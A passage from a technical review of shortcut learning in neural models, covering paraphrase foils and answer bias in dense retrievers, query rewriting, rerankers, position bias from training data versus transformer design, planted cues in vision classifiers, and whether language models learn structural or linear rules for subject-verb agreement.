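Retrievers have improved since the models in the foil test came out, and many now accept an instruction with the query, such as a request to retrieve the answer to a question. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested eight prominent embedding models by adding a paraphrase of each question to the documents. The paraphrase closely resembles the question but doesn't answer it. On a set of science questions, all eight models did worse with the paraphrases present, whatever the instruction.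 The best of them, F2LLM-v2-4B, ranked the answer first for 21.4% of questions without the paraphrases and 6.2% with them.

Those scores were low to begin with. The effect is clearer on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Myntti and colleagues tested Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on it before and after extra training, and the table shows how often the model ranked the right paragraph first.

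| Documents to search | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs only | 72.4% | 70.6% |
| With unrelated questions added | 68.5% | 70.2% |
| With paraphrased questions added | 1.4% | 47.0% |

Adding unrelated questions did little harm, so the larger number of candidates does not explain the collapse. The right paragraph was still in the top five for 77.8% of questions, so the paraphrase usually pushed it down by only a few places. A language model that reads several results would often still receive the answer.

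Matching words are only part of the problem, because a model can also rank a paraphrase of the question above the answer, even when the paraphrase uses different words. The model treats similarity to the question as relevance. Myntti and colleagues suspected that training was responsible, since the wrong candidates in ordinary training come from the documents and are almost never restated questions. Their extra training included paraphrases as wrong answers in half of the examples. The same training without them brought no improvement on paraphrases. In a translation task, two of the eight models still put the right sentence first about 95% of the time in their best setting, even with paraphrases added, so using a single vector per document does not make this failure inevitable.

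A retriever can also favour words that are not in the query at all. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, asked whether retrievers look for the answer that their underlying language model expects. For each question, they took the expected answer and an alternative of the same type and computed

x = log p(expected answer) − log p(alternative),

where p is the probability that the language model's word-prediction layer gives to the answer when applied to the retriever's representation. They then compared the retrieval scores of two short passages that were identical except for the answer. In all eight retrievers, a larger x went with a larger advantage for the passage with the expected answer. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for DPR, an early dense retriever, to 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

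The expected answer is usually true, so preferring it is not necessarily a mistake. Avigad and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with two passages. One gave the expected answer but described the wrong relation, while the other described the right relation but gave the alternative answer. The correlations were weaker, from 0.13 to 0.30, but still positive for every retriever. When a question had several valid answers, all the retrievers also favoured familiar ones. That could hide rarer or more recent answers, for instance when a disease has several treatments.

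Avigad and colleagues expect this bias to grow as the underlying models learn more facts. Their own results on this are mixed, since the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding had a lower correlation (0.47) than the version half its size. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores, so expected answers influence the ranking but don't determine it.

A model can know facts without using them to choose between texts. *Fact Or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) compared 12 embedding models with the language models they came from. The embedding models were 12 to 43 percentage points less accurate on a test of factual knowledge. When GPT-4.1 reworded the correct answers while keeping them true, more than two thirds of the embedding models' correct choices became wrong.

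Some evidence also suggests that better retrievers depend less on wording. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) examined searches of classical Arabic poetry. On one dataset, shared words were the better predictor of success only for BM25, while embedding similarity was the better predictor for the dense retrievers. The more capable dense retrievers also depended less on shared words, but that trend comes from nine models and did not appear on a second dataset.

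### Rewriting the query

If the query's wording attracts the wrong documents, changing the query might help. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this on six retrievers, which were ColBERTv2 and five from the foil experiments' main group. In the simplest, a language model rephrases the query. HyDE instead has the model write an invented document that answers the query, then searches with that document's vector. Query2Doc appends an invented document to the original query. The other two methods are versions of HyDE and Query2Doc that give the language model extra training.

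Simple rephrasing lowered the average t-statistic for the preferences for brevity, literal matches, early position and repetition by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02, while the other methods lowered it by 20% to 30%. But rephrasing barely helped against foils that combined these cues.

| Method | RetroMAE | Contriever, fine-tuned | COCO-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Rephrased query | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
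| Query2Doc | 2.8% | 3.2% | 18.0% |
| HyDE | 2.8% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| HyDE with extra training | 2.8% | 5.2% | 26.0% |

The contradiction arises because the t-statistic depends on how much the score differences vary, as well as on their average. Suppose a retriever scores short documents 0.10 higher on average over 200 pairs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The t-statistic is then 9.4. If rephrasing makes the scores noisier and doubles the standard deviation, the t-statistic halves to 4.7, although the average preference is the same.

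Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly retrieval scores correlated with each cue. Rephrasing weakened the correlation with document length by 10%, but strengthened the correlations with literal overlap and answer position. HyDE weakened the correlation with length by 56% and with literal overlap by 20%. Every method strengthened the correlation with repetition, probably because language models tend to repeat the query's terms when they write an answer.

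The 26% result for HyDE with extra training is weak evidence of how well the method would work in a real search. The extra training used the original article behind each test pair, so the language model had already read the text containing the answer. In a real search, that text has yet to be found, so it cannot be used for training. Ordinary HyDE does not have this advantage, but it still draws on what the language model remembers. It may therefore help most with well-known facts and steer the search towards an expected answer, the same tendency that Avigad and colleagues found in retrievers.

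### Reading the query and the document together

Many search systems add a second stage. The retriever selects a limited number of documents, then a slower model called a reranker processes each one together with the query and sorts them again. The reranker can use the query to find the publisher in a document and ignore the rest. This removes the main limitation of document vectors computed in advance.

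Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* that matching words still influence rerankers. They compared six rerankers with BM25 on Natural Questions, on questions about scientific papers (LitQA2) and on claims that need fact-checking (DRUID). The table shows how often selected systems ranked a correct passage first.

| System | Natural Questions | LitQA2 | DRUID |
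|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46% | 67% | 66% |
| BGE reranker | 68% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 50% | 73% |

GPT-4o's low score on LitQA2 is probably due to limits on its input length. On DRUID, even the best rerankers beat BM25, a simple word-matching method, by only seven points. All six rerankers matched BM25's ranking more closely than the correct labels. That agreement alone proves little, because BM25 was often right and there were only a few passages to rank for each claim.

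Stronger evidence comes from the cases where the rerankers failed. Hagström and colleagues computed, for each query,

D = (highest BM25 score of a correct passage) − (highest BM25 score of an incorrect passage).

The rerankers made many more mistakes when D was strongly negative, meaning that an incorrect passage shared far more of the query's words than any correct one. Some of these passages were also difficult because they made sense only with information from elsewhere in the document. Adding page titles raised the BGE reranker's score on Natural Questions from 68% to 76%, so missing context was part of the problem.

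A prompt written for fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score on DRUID from 73% to 83%, and its choices then agreed more with the correct labels than with BM25, which ranks text by matching words. Unclear instructions may therefore explain some of the model's apparent bias toward matching words.

These rerankers date from 2024 or earlier, and newer language models probably rank passages better. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, used directly instead of through embeddings, scored 64.5 on retrieval tasks, while Octen-8B, the embedding model with the best overall score, scored 56.0. The benchmark measures general performance and doesn't specifically test cases where matching words compete with the answer, so the higher score may have causes other than less reliance on matching words.

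Rerankers also offer some protection against manipulated documents. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* reports that many poisoned documents that score highly in retrieval lose much of their effect after reranking. But a reranker can only sort what the retriever passes on, so if enough foils fill the retriever's list, the document with the answer never reaches the reranker.

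## Does the preference come from the training data or from the model's design?

Dense retrievers may have learned their preference for early answers from their training data. Yu and colleagues point out that news articles open with the key facts, and that relevant passages mostly come early in the documents of MS MARCO, a large set of search queries often used to train retrievers. The preference could also come from how the models process text. Comparing already trained retrievers cannot separate the two explanations, because they differ in both data and design. Yu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the same models on data that differed only in where the evidence was.

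### Moving the evidence in the training data

The researchers divided English Wikipedia articles of 256 to 8,192 characters into three equal parts. For each part, GPT-4o-mini wrote a query that only that part should answer. Because it sometimes failed, three rerankers scored every query against all three parts. The researchers kept a query only if each reranker scored the intended part at least 0.3 higher than both of the others, which left 481,236 of the 2.9 million queries (16%). A separate language model then checked some of these without knowing which part was intended. For 90% of those it checked, it found the answer only in the intended part.

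About 70% of the surviving queries had their evidence at the beginning. Yu and colleagues therefore made four training sets of about 40,900 examples each, drawing equal numbers from each range of article lengths. The evidence was always at the beginning in one set, always in the middle in another, always at the end in a third, and spread evenly over the three parts in the fourth. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each set, for 32 runs in all. The models have 110 million to 1.1 billion parameters and represent word order in different ways. Four are encoders, in which every word can draw on the whole text, and four are decoders, in which a word can draw only on itself and the words before it.

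The loss falls when a model scores the right article above the others in its batch. If every training query concerns the first third of an article, a model can ignore the other two thirds without increasing the loss, but this shortcut fails when the evidence appears later in the article.

One of the tests, SQuAD-PosQ, groups questions by how far into a paragraph the answer starts. The score for each group, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the closer the right paragraph comes to the top of the first ten results. The position sensitivity index compares the worst group with the best:

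PSI = 1 − (lowest group score) / (highest group score).

Qwen3-0.6B, trained on evidence at the end, scored 0.415 when the answer started within the first 100 characters and 0.702 when it started after the first 500. Its index is 1 − 0.415/0.702 = 0.409. Training it on evidence at the beginning reversed the pattern, with scores of 0.672 and 0.407. The table gives the index for all 32 runs.

| Model | Beginning | Middle | End | Balanced |
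|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer-base | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

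All eight models retrieved best when the evidence was near its usual position in the training data. Training on balanced data reduced the position-sensitivity index by 56% to 87% on this and two other position tests, compared with the most sensitive of the three versions trained on skewed data. That baseline makes the reduction look larger. Compared with the least sensitive version, the reduction on SQuAD-PosQ was 39% to 76%. Balanced training caused little loss of accuracy. It gave the highest average score for five of the eight models, and the other three scored at most 0.007 below their best skewed version.

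The opening of an article also differs from the rest in content, so a model might have learned to prefer introductory material rather than whatever comes first. To separate the effects of content and position, Yu and colleagues rearranged each document so that the same evidence appeared at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Position accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation in average scores in the skewed versions of two models, but at most 2% in the balanced versions. The preference also carried over from English training to six other languages, so quirks of the generated English queries are unlikely to explain it.

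Ordinary benchmarks can hide this shortcut or even reward it. Averaged over three standard retrieval datasets, the models trained on beginnings scored 0.393 and the balanced ones 0.345. In two of these datasets, most of the evidence comes early. In the third, SciFact, it is more spread out, and the balanced models scored higher, 0.393 to 0.351.

### Tendencies that remained

The models had slight preferences before fine-tuning. Removing the last third of a document changed Qwen3-0.6B's document vector by 0.102, while removing either of the other thirds changed it by less than 0.015. Training on beginnings reversed this preference. Removing the first third then had the largest effect (0.257), and removing the last third had a much smaller one (0.029).

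Some of these tendencies survived fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues also moved the relevant passage through ten places in a document and compared the query's vector with the document's each time. In five models, the similarity peaked at the position favored in the training data. In GPT-2, it peaked at the last place after all three kinds of skewed training, although it varied by less than 0.01 across the ten places. The similarity peaked at the sixth place in BERT trained on endings, and at the first place in TinyLlama trained on middles. The search results of all three models still followed the training data.

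Design also determines whether position can serve as a cue. BERT gets each word's position from position embeddings, vectors that it adds to the word vectors. When Yu and colleagues set these to zero and repeated the fine-tuning, skewed data no longer produced a preference for either end, though the model could still retrieve documents. TinyLlama-NoPE also has no position encoding, yet it learned the preferences. It is a decoder, so each word can draw only on earlier words, and this restriction gives the model some information about word order.

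### Why causal attention favours early words

That rule, called causal masking, is central to the case for design. All eight models are transformers, networks that combine information from different words through an operation called attention. In each layer, attention gives every token (a word or word piece) a weighted average of the vectors it can draw on. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network made only of causally masked attention layers, the first token eventually supplies all the content of every other token. The influence of token j, for any j above 1, shrinks at least as fast as

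(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t,

where t is the number of layers and ε is a small positive constant.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and each token gives equal weight to itself and all the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's vector contains equal shares of all three. In the next layer, it averages vectors that already contain part of the first token, so the first token's share grows.

| Network | Share of first token | Share of second token | Share of third token |
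|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Ten layers | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old vector | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Working language models do not collapse onto the first token like this. They have residual connections, which add a layer's output to the old vector instead of replacing it. The last row of the table simulates this, and the resulting influence is U-shaped, lowest for tokens in the middle. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly each layer of ten language models mixes in new content. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between their predictions of each token's influence and the measured values was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

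*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found the U shape in Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks with random parameters, so training data cannot be its original source. Pretraining did not flatten it. In Qwen2-0.5B, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before pretraining and about 1,000 times after.

Chowdhury leaves open whether fine-tuning aimed at particular positions could override the U shape. The retrievers that Yu and colleagues trained on middle positions suggest it can, at least for search results. But the U shape describes how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a token, not how accurate retrieval is, so it could persist in a retriever that favours the middle. Causal masking also cannot explain why encoders favour early evidence, because encoders do not use it.

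### Does attention fade with distance?

A second argument from design concerns rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current language models use. The attention between two tokens depends on the product of one token's query vector and the other's key vector. RoPE rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its token's position, so the product depends on the distance between the tokens. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) attributes position bias to causal attention, which favours distant content, and RoPE, which favours nearby content. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) also reports that RoPE can make attention decline with distance on average.

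The strength of this decline depends on the speed of rotation. RoPE splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. If a query and a key point in the same direction before rotation, a pair that turns by θ per token contributes in proportion to cos(θ × distance). The slowest pair turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so at a distance of 1,000 tokens the cosine is still 0.995. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so its contribution rises and falls with distance instead of fading.

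Queries and keys need not point in the same direction. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for random queries and keys, the expected product is zero at every distance. It also proves that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes attention peak at exactly that distance. Parts of the language model Gemma 7B use this to attend to the token just before the current one. *LLM Biases* (2026) also concludes that RoPE can favour certain positions without necessarily favouring recent or early ones. RoPE therefore makes it easy for a model to learn a preference for nearby words, but the queries and keys that produce this preference come from training.

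Even a built-in penalty for distance does not ensure that nearby words have the most influence. ALiBi, another position encoding, subtracts a fixed amount m from the attention score for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues calculated that after t layers of causal attention, influence peaks at a distance of about t/(e^m − 1). For m = 0.1, the peak is about 114 tokens back with 12 layers and 228 with 24. The calculation leaves out residual connections, which shift influence towards recent tokens.

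### Data and design acting together

Wu and colleagues also attributed position bias partly to the training data. When they trained small attention networks on data with no position bias, the networks still favoured early items, and this preference was stronger in networks with more layers. Accuracy was worst in the middle only when the training data put the answers at the two ends.

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch to recall items from 64-item lists. Models that had to recall the last few items learned to favour the end of the list, as their task required. When the task was to recall the whole list in any order, models usually started from the beginning, although every position counted equally. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the middle worst.

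Uniform data thus produced a preference for the beginning of the list, which suggests that the preference comes from the model's design. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, showed the same preference, but T5, whose encoder reads the whole list at once, started recalling from anywhere in it. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the preference requires both left-to-right processing and a task that covers the whole list. They tested only one network of each alternative kind, so other differences between the networks could also matter. The models trained on whole lists recalled nearly everything, so their preference mainly affected where they started.

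### Planted cues in images

Researchers can test the role of design by planting the same cue in the training images of different networks. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a small white patch to the images in four datasets, with its location indicating the class. All the networks were almost perfect on test images with the patch and much worse without it. Vision transformers, which apply attention to pieces of an image, lost the most accuracy. Convolutional networks lost the least, and fully connected networks were in between.

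This loss reflects more than reliance on the patch, because a network that is poor at learning digits or clothes from a small dataset would also do badly once the patch was gone. Higher learning rates made the loss larger. In Puli and colleagues' experiment on hair colour, however, a higher rate combined with more weight decay went with better worst-group accuracy, so the effect of the learning rate evidently depends on the setting.

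Which architecture relies more on the shortcut varies with the task. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used handwritten digits filled with textures that always matched the digit in the first stage of training. When texture and digit conflicted in a later test, a small convolutional network identified only 3.2% of the digits, while a small attention-based network identified 48.0%. On a simpler task with four shapes and a highly predictive texture, a convolutional network scored 5.6% and a transformer 3.8%.

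Networks in the same family can also differ. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) gave each class of training images its own tint, and a transformer that selects which parts of an image to process appeared to rely on the tint less than a standard one. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, planted cues in both position and brightness, and found that transformers without position encodings almost entirely ignored the real content. This may be because these transformers treat an image as an unordered set of pieces, which makes shape hard to recognise but leaves brightness intact. Removing position information stopped BERT from relying on one shortcut, but here it may have made the real content harder to use.

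### Does a cue's early reliability matter later?

The order in which a model sees the data might also affect its preference. Park and colleagues laid textures over CIFAR-10 photographs and trained two convolutional networks in two stages. They varied how often the texture matched the class in the first stage, then made the texture highly predictive for all networks in the second. The table shows average accuracy on photographs with a conflicting texture.

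| Texture matches class in first stage | After first stage | After one pass of second stage | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The accuracies after the first stage show the effect of predictivity rather than timing, because the networks had seen no other data. Timing matters only to the extent that the differences survive the second stage. Most of the advantage disappeared after a single pass, and none remained after 48. More of it survived on the digit task, where, after one pass, the convolutional network still scored 63.3% if the texture had matched 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% if it had matched 75% of the time. An unreliable texture early in training delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. Degrading the images also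 did not help when the texture still matched every time.

Training data also made a large difference when the network's features were fixed. Park and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to seven fixed sets of image features, most of them from pretrained convolutional networks and transformers. Average accuracy on photographs where texture and object conflicted was 56.9% when the texture matched the object at chance level in the training data, 44.9% when it matched 75% of the time and 11.4% when it always matched. The classifiers therefore kept using the objects even when only a minority of training examples broke the match.

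### Why position is an easier case

A model's design determines which cues it can extract and which it favors before it has learned a task, and its training data determine which of those cues are worth using. In Yu and colleagues' retrievers, about 41,000 training examples were enough to redirect the search results. Their experiment shows that skewed data can cause position bias, but it does not measure how much of the bias in existing retrievers comes from MS MARCO, and the result may not hold for much larger models or longer documents.

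Position is also unusually easy to balance, because researchers can change it without changing the right answer. A sentence that names a game's publisher answers the same question at the start of a document or at the end. Word choice and nearness in a conversation are harder to change without affecting meaning. Replacing "delicious" in a restaurant review can change the label, and moving a remark twenty turns earlier can change what it refers to and whether it still explains the emotion. Even in documents, position is not perfectly separated from content. When Yu and colleagues moved the evidence, its content accounted for 28% of the variation in average scores for Qwen3-0.6B trained on beginnings.

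Balancing a cue in the training data also requires identifying it and finding enough examples of every combination. Yu and colleagues could locate the evidence by dividing each document into thirds, but their rarest combination of length and position had only 8,189 examples, which limited the size of all four training sets. Cues tied to meaning are harder to label and can combine in many more ways, so some combinations may hardly occur in the data.

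## Do language models follow sentence structure or the nearest word?

Subject-verb agreement is a good test of whether a model follows sentence structure or the nearest word, because the right answer doesn't depend on an annotator's judgement. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. The nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular but doesn't affect the verb.

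A model could choose a verb's form by either of two rules. The structural rule makes the verb agree with its subject, which requires knowing how the words group into phrases. The linear rule makes the verb agree with the most recent noun. The linear rule is a shortcut, since the core evidence is the subject's number.

### Why most sentences fit both rules

When the subject comes right before the verb, as it often does, matching the verb to the subject or to the most recent noun gives the same answer. The two rules also give the same answer when a noun between the subject and the verb has the same number as the subject, as in "the keys to the cabinets are". They differ only when the most recent noun is an attractor, an intervening noun whose number differs from the subject's.

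In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained networks to predict, from the words before a verb, whether it would be singular or plural. Networks that received only the nouns, in order, were wrong in 4.2% to 4.5% of cases. These networks could use the whole sequence of nouns, so their error rate is not that of the linear rule, which uses only the nearest noun. Still, the result shows that a model can get about 95% of verbs right without most of the words that reveal a sentence's structure. Only a small minority of sentences contain attractors (nouns between the subject and verb that differ in number from the subject), and training on the rest does little to favor the structural rule.

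### Errors by number of attractors

Linzen and colleagues' main network was an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and updates an internal memory. With all the words available, it made errors in only 0.83% of cases. Accuracy stayed high even when the subject and verb were 15 words apart, as long as no nouns came between them. Competing nouns reduced accuracy much more than distance did.

The researchers also tested language models trained only to predict the next word. A model passed if it gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. The table shows error rates.

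| Model | One attractor | Four attractors |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained to predict verb number | 4.1% | 17.6% |
| Small language model | 32.6% | over 50% |
| Google's language model | 28.5% | worse than always choosing the singular |

The LSTM used more than the nouns, since networks given only nouns made errors in up to 84% of sentences with four attractors. But it depended heavily on small grammatical words. With one attractor, it made errors in 3.2% of sentences without a relative clause and 9.9% of sentences with one, such as "the landmarks that this article lists here are". When the relative clause lacked an opening word such as "that", the error rate rose to 25%.

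Google's model had about a billion parameters and was among the best of its time, so Linzen and colleagues concluded from its results that predicting the next word was not enough to learn agreement. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes how Gulordava and colleagues overturned this conclusion two years later, when LSTMs they trained only on next-word prediction reached high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

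### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Attractors still affect recent models, though not always enough to change the answer. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested transformers on phrases such as "the slogan on the posters", followed by "was" or "were". Attractors had no overall effect on the probability of the right verb. But after a singular subject, a plural attractor made the wrong verb about five times as probable (2.4 bits less surprising).

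Both results can hold if the wrong verb starts out very unlikely. For instance, the nearby noun might raise "were" from 0.2% to 1% while "was" stays close to 30%. The noun changes the probabilities, but "was" still ranks above "were".

Models might also succeed by memorising which verbs follow which nouns. To rule this out, Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, added invented nouns to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts text and images. They trained only the vectors of the new words. In one condition, the captions were the same for singular and plural, so only the pictures showed whether there was one creature or several.

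The models then chose between verb forms in sentences with zero to three attractors. Accuracy fell as attractors were added but stayed above chance. A model that strictly followed the linear rule would get every sentence with an attractor wrong. But the subject was always the first noun, so "agree with the first noun" would have worked as well as the structural rule.

*Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) avoids this problem by putting one noun before the subject and another after it, as in "near the lakes, the dog by the trees barks", so neither the first noun nor the most recent one gives the right verb. The models' accuracy ranged from poor to nearly 100%, depending on their training data. Studdiford and Misra take the study to show that a surface cue, the regular pairing of particular nouns and verbs such as "cat" and "meows", helps models learn the structural rule.

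High accuracy does not prove that a model has learned one general rule. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models still struggle with agreement in complex sentences that people also find hard, which may mean the models have learned a collection of more specific patterns.

### Which rule do networks choose when both fit?

Ordinary text contains some attractors, so a model may learn the structural rule from them. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) tested which rule networks learn when the training examples for a task fit both a structural rule and one based on word order.

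In the first task, a network turned a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For the statement "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the structural rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, which gives "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" In every training question, the main verb's auxiliary was also the first one, so both rules gave the correct answer.

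The second task was to change sentences from past to present tense. Past-tense verbs such as "swam" are the same for singular and plural, so the network had to work out whether the present-tense verb should be singular or plural. In training, the subject and the last noun before the verb always had the same number.

The rules gave different answers on the test sentences. The table gives the median percentage of correct choices over 100 runs. Most errors followed the linear rule.

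| Network | Questions | Present tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2% | 4% |
| GRU, a relative of the LSTM | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| Tree-based network, correct sentence structure | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-based network, wrong sentence structure | 5% | 7% |

The GRU with attention seemed to favour the structural rule for questions but followed the linear rule for tense, so testing a model on one task is not enough. Only the network built around each sentence's correct structure followed the structural rule in both tasks. The ordinary GRU could learn that rule, reaching 100% on questions and 91% on tense when the training data included examples that required it, so its failure on ambiguous data reflects a bias rather than an inability to learn the rule.

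### Learning structure late

Transformers seemed to have the same preference. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that they strongly favoured linear rules and attributed the models' success with grammar to large amounts of training data. But Murty, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon.

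Those experiments stopped once accuracy levelled off on ordinary validation examples, where both rules always give the right answer. Murty and colleagues kept training for 300,000 steps. At the usual stopping point, average accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different answers was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. By the end it had reached about 80%, and some runs were nearly perfect. They called this delayed improvement "structural grokking"; "grokking" is when a network suddenly succeeds on new examples long after it has mastered its training data. Networks of medium depth did best, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely learned the structural rule.

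The training objective also mattered. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on up to five tasks. Language modelling computes the loss on every word, including those in the original statement, while the other objectives count only the answer or part of it. All five gave nearly perfect accuracy on ordinary test examples, but only language modelling consistently led to the structural rule. Even with language modelling, accuracy in applying that rule averaged about 75% on questions and tense, because some runs reached 100% and others did much worse.

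A GRU also learned the structural rule for questions when it was trained as a language model. The earlier failures of such networks were therefore due at least partly to the training objective. A network does not need a built-in tree structure to learn the rule.

### Which data tip the outcome

Models trained on language modelling do not always learn the structural rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that learning it depends on training with centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main one. In "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a clause separates "unicorn" from its verb. In "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes last, so nearby words are enough to predict each verb.

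The question task also includes statements that the network only has to copy. These can contain centre embedding, but they don't show how to turn a centre-embedded sentence into a question. Qin and colleagues left the training questions unchanged and varied the statements, with 50 runs for each version. Every run failed to learn the structural rule when there were no statements, or when the extra clause in the statements always came at the end. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the structural rule.

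Mixed data made the outcome unpredictable. When 10% of the statements had the extra clause at the end, stable runs finished near either 0% or 100% on the separating questions, although they differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Other runs kept swinging between the two rules. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also describes bimodal results in a similar experiment with 80 runs per setting. An average of 50% can therefore come from two groups of networks, each consistently following a different rule.

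Qin and colleagues found that what networks learn also depends on how many different sentence structures appear among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than five, networks memorised the structures they had seen and could not extend the rule to others. Between five and 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, networks reliably learned the structural rule. But when 99% of the statements had the clause at the end, more variety in the remaining 1% led networks to learn the linear rule instead.

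These experiments use artificial sentences with a vocabulary of about 70 words. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with Wikipedia text. They removed deeply nested sentences and sentences with nouns between the subject and verb, then trained small GPT-2 models on the rest. These models chose the right verb in 56.0% of the pairs in CLAMS, a test of subject-verb agreement where guessing gives 50%. Models scored 61.5% when they were trained first on text that included some of the removed sentences and then on text without them.

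The gain was small, perhaps because each stage used only 50 million tokens and the second stage contained no further evidence for the structural rule. It disappeared when the same English words had different token numbers in the two stages, so what the models had learned about structure was evidently tied to particular words.

### Does late learning contradict the blocking theories?

In gradient starvation, a strong cue blocks a weaker one. This seems to predict that these transformers will never learn the structural rule, because the linear rule is right for every training question.

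Much of the conflict disappears once we consider that a language model must predict the words of the statements as well as the questions. After "my unicorn who doesn't sing", it needs to keep track of "unicorn" to predict the next verb well, and a rule about moving the first auxiliary does not help. Learning structure therefore still lowers the loss after the network has mastered the questions. Without centre-embedded statements, all 50 of Qin and colleagues' runs kept the linear rule to the end, much as a blocking theory would predict.

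This doesn't explain why a network applies structure to questions too. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a single structural grammar describes the whole dataset more simply than a set of linear rules. They scored grammars on simplicity and fit to the data, and the structural grammar usually scored better where transformers learned the structural rule. In one case a linear grammar scored better, and there the transformers didn't learn the structural rule. Marty and colleagues similarly describe learning as compression, in which a complex rule is favored once it shortens the description of the data.

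Qin and colleagues' experiments on tense also support this explanation. In those experiments, even the centre-embedded sentences fitted both rules for the main verb, and the networks had no separate sentences to copy. Most runs still learned the structural rule when half of the sentences were centre-embedded. Simplicity could explain this result, but a need to correct errors could not.

A transformer can contain a subnetwork that follows sentence structure before the full network's test scores show it. Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of a transformer's attention heads, the parts that carry out attention in parallel, and left its other parameters unchanged. At training step 15,000, the full network chose the right auxiliary in 30% of the questions that separate sentence structure from word order. Keeping one set of heads raised the score to 100%. Keeping another lowered it to 0%, though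 that subnetwork still answered ordinary questions perfectly. The structural subnetwork had appeared by about step 9,000, when the full network scored only 5%.

The researchers used 100 separating questions to select the heads, so the selection might have created the structural rule. This is less likely because the same procedure failed on networks with random parameters. Both subnetworks remained until the end of training. The structural rule forms earlier, so the late change is partly in its influence on the answer. Ahuja and colleagues found no linear subnetwork when they supplemented the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that only the structural rule could explain.

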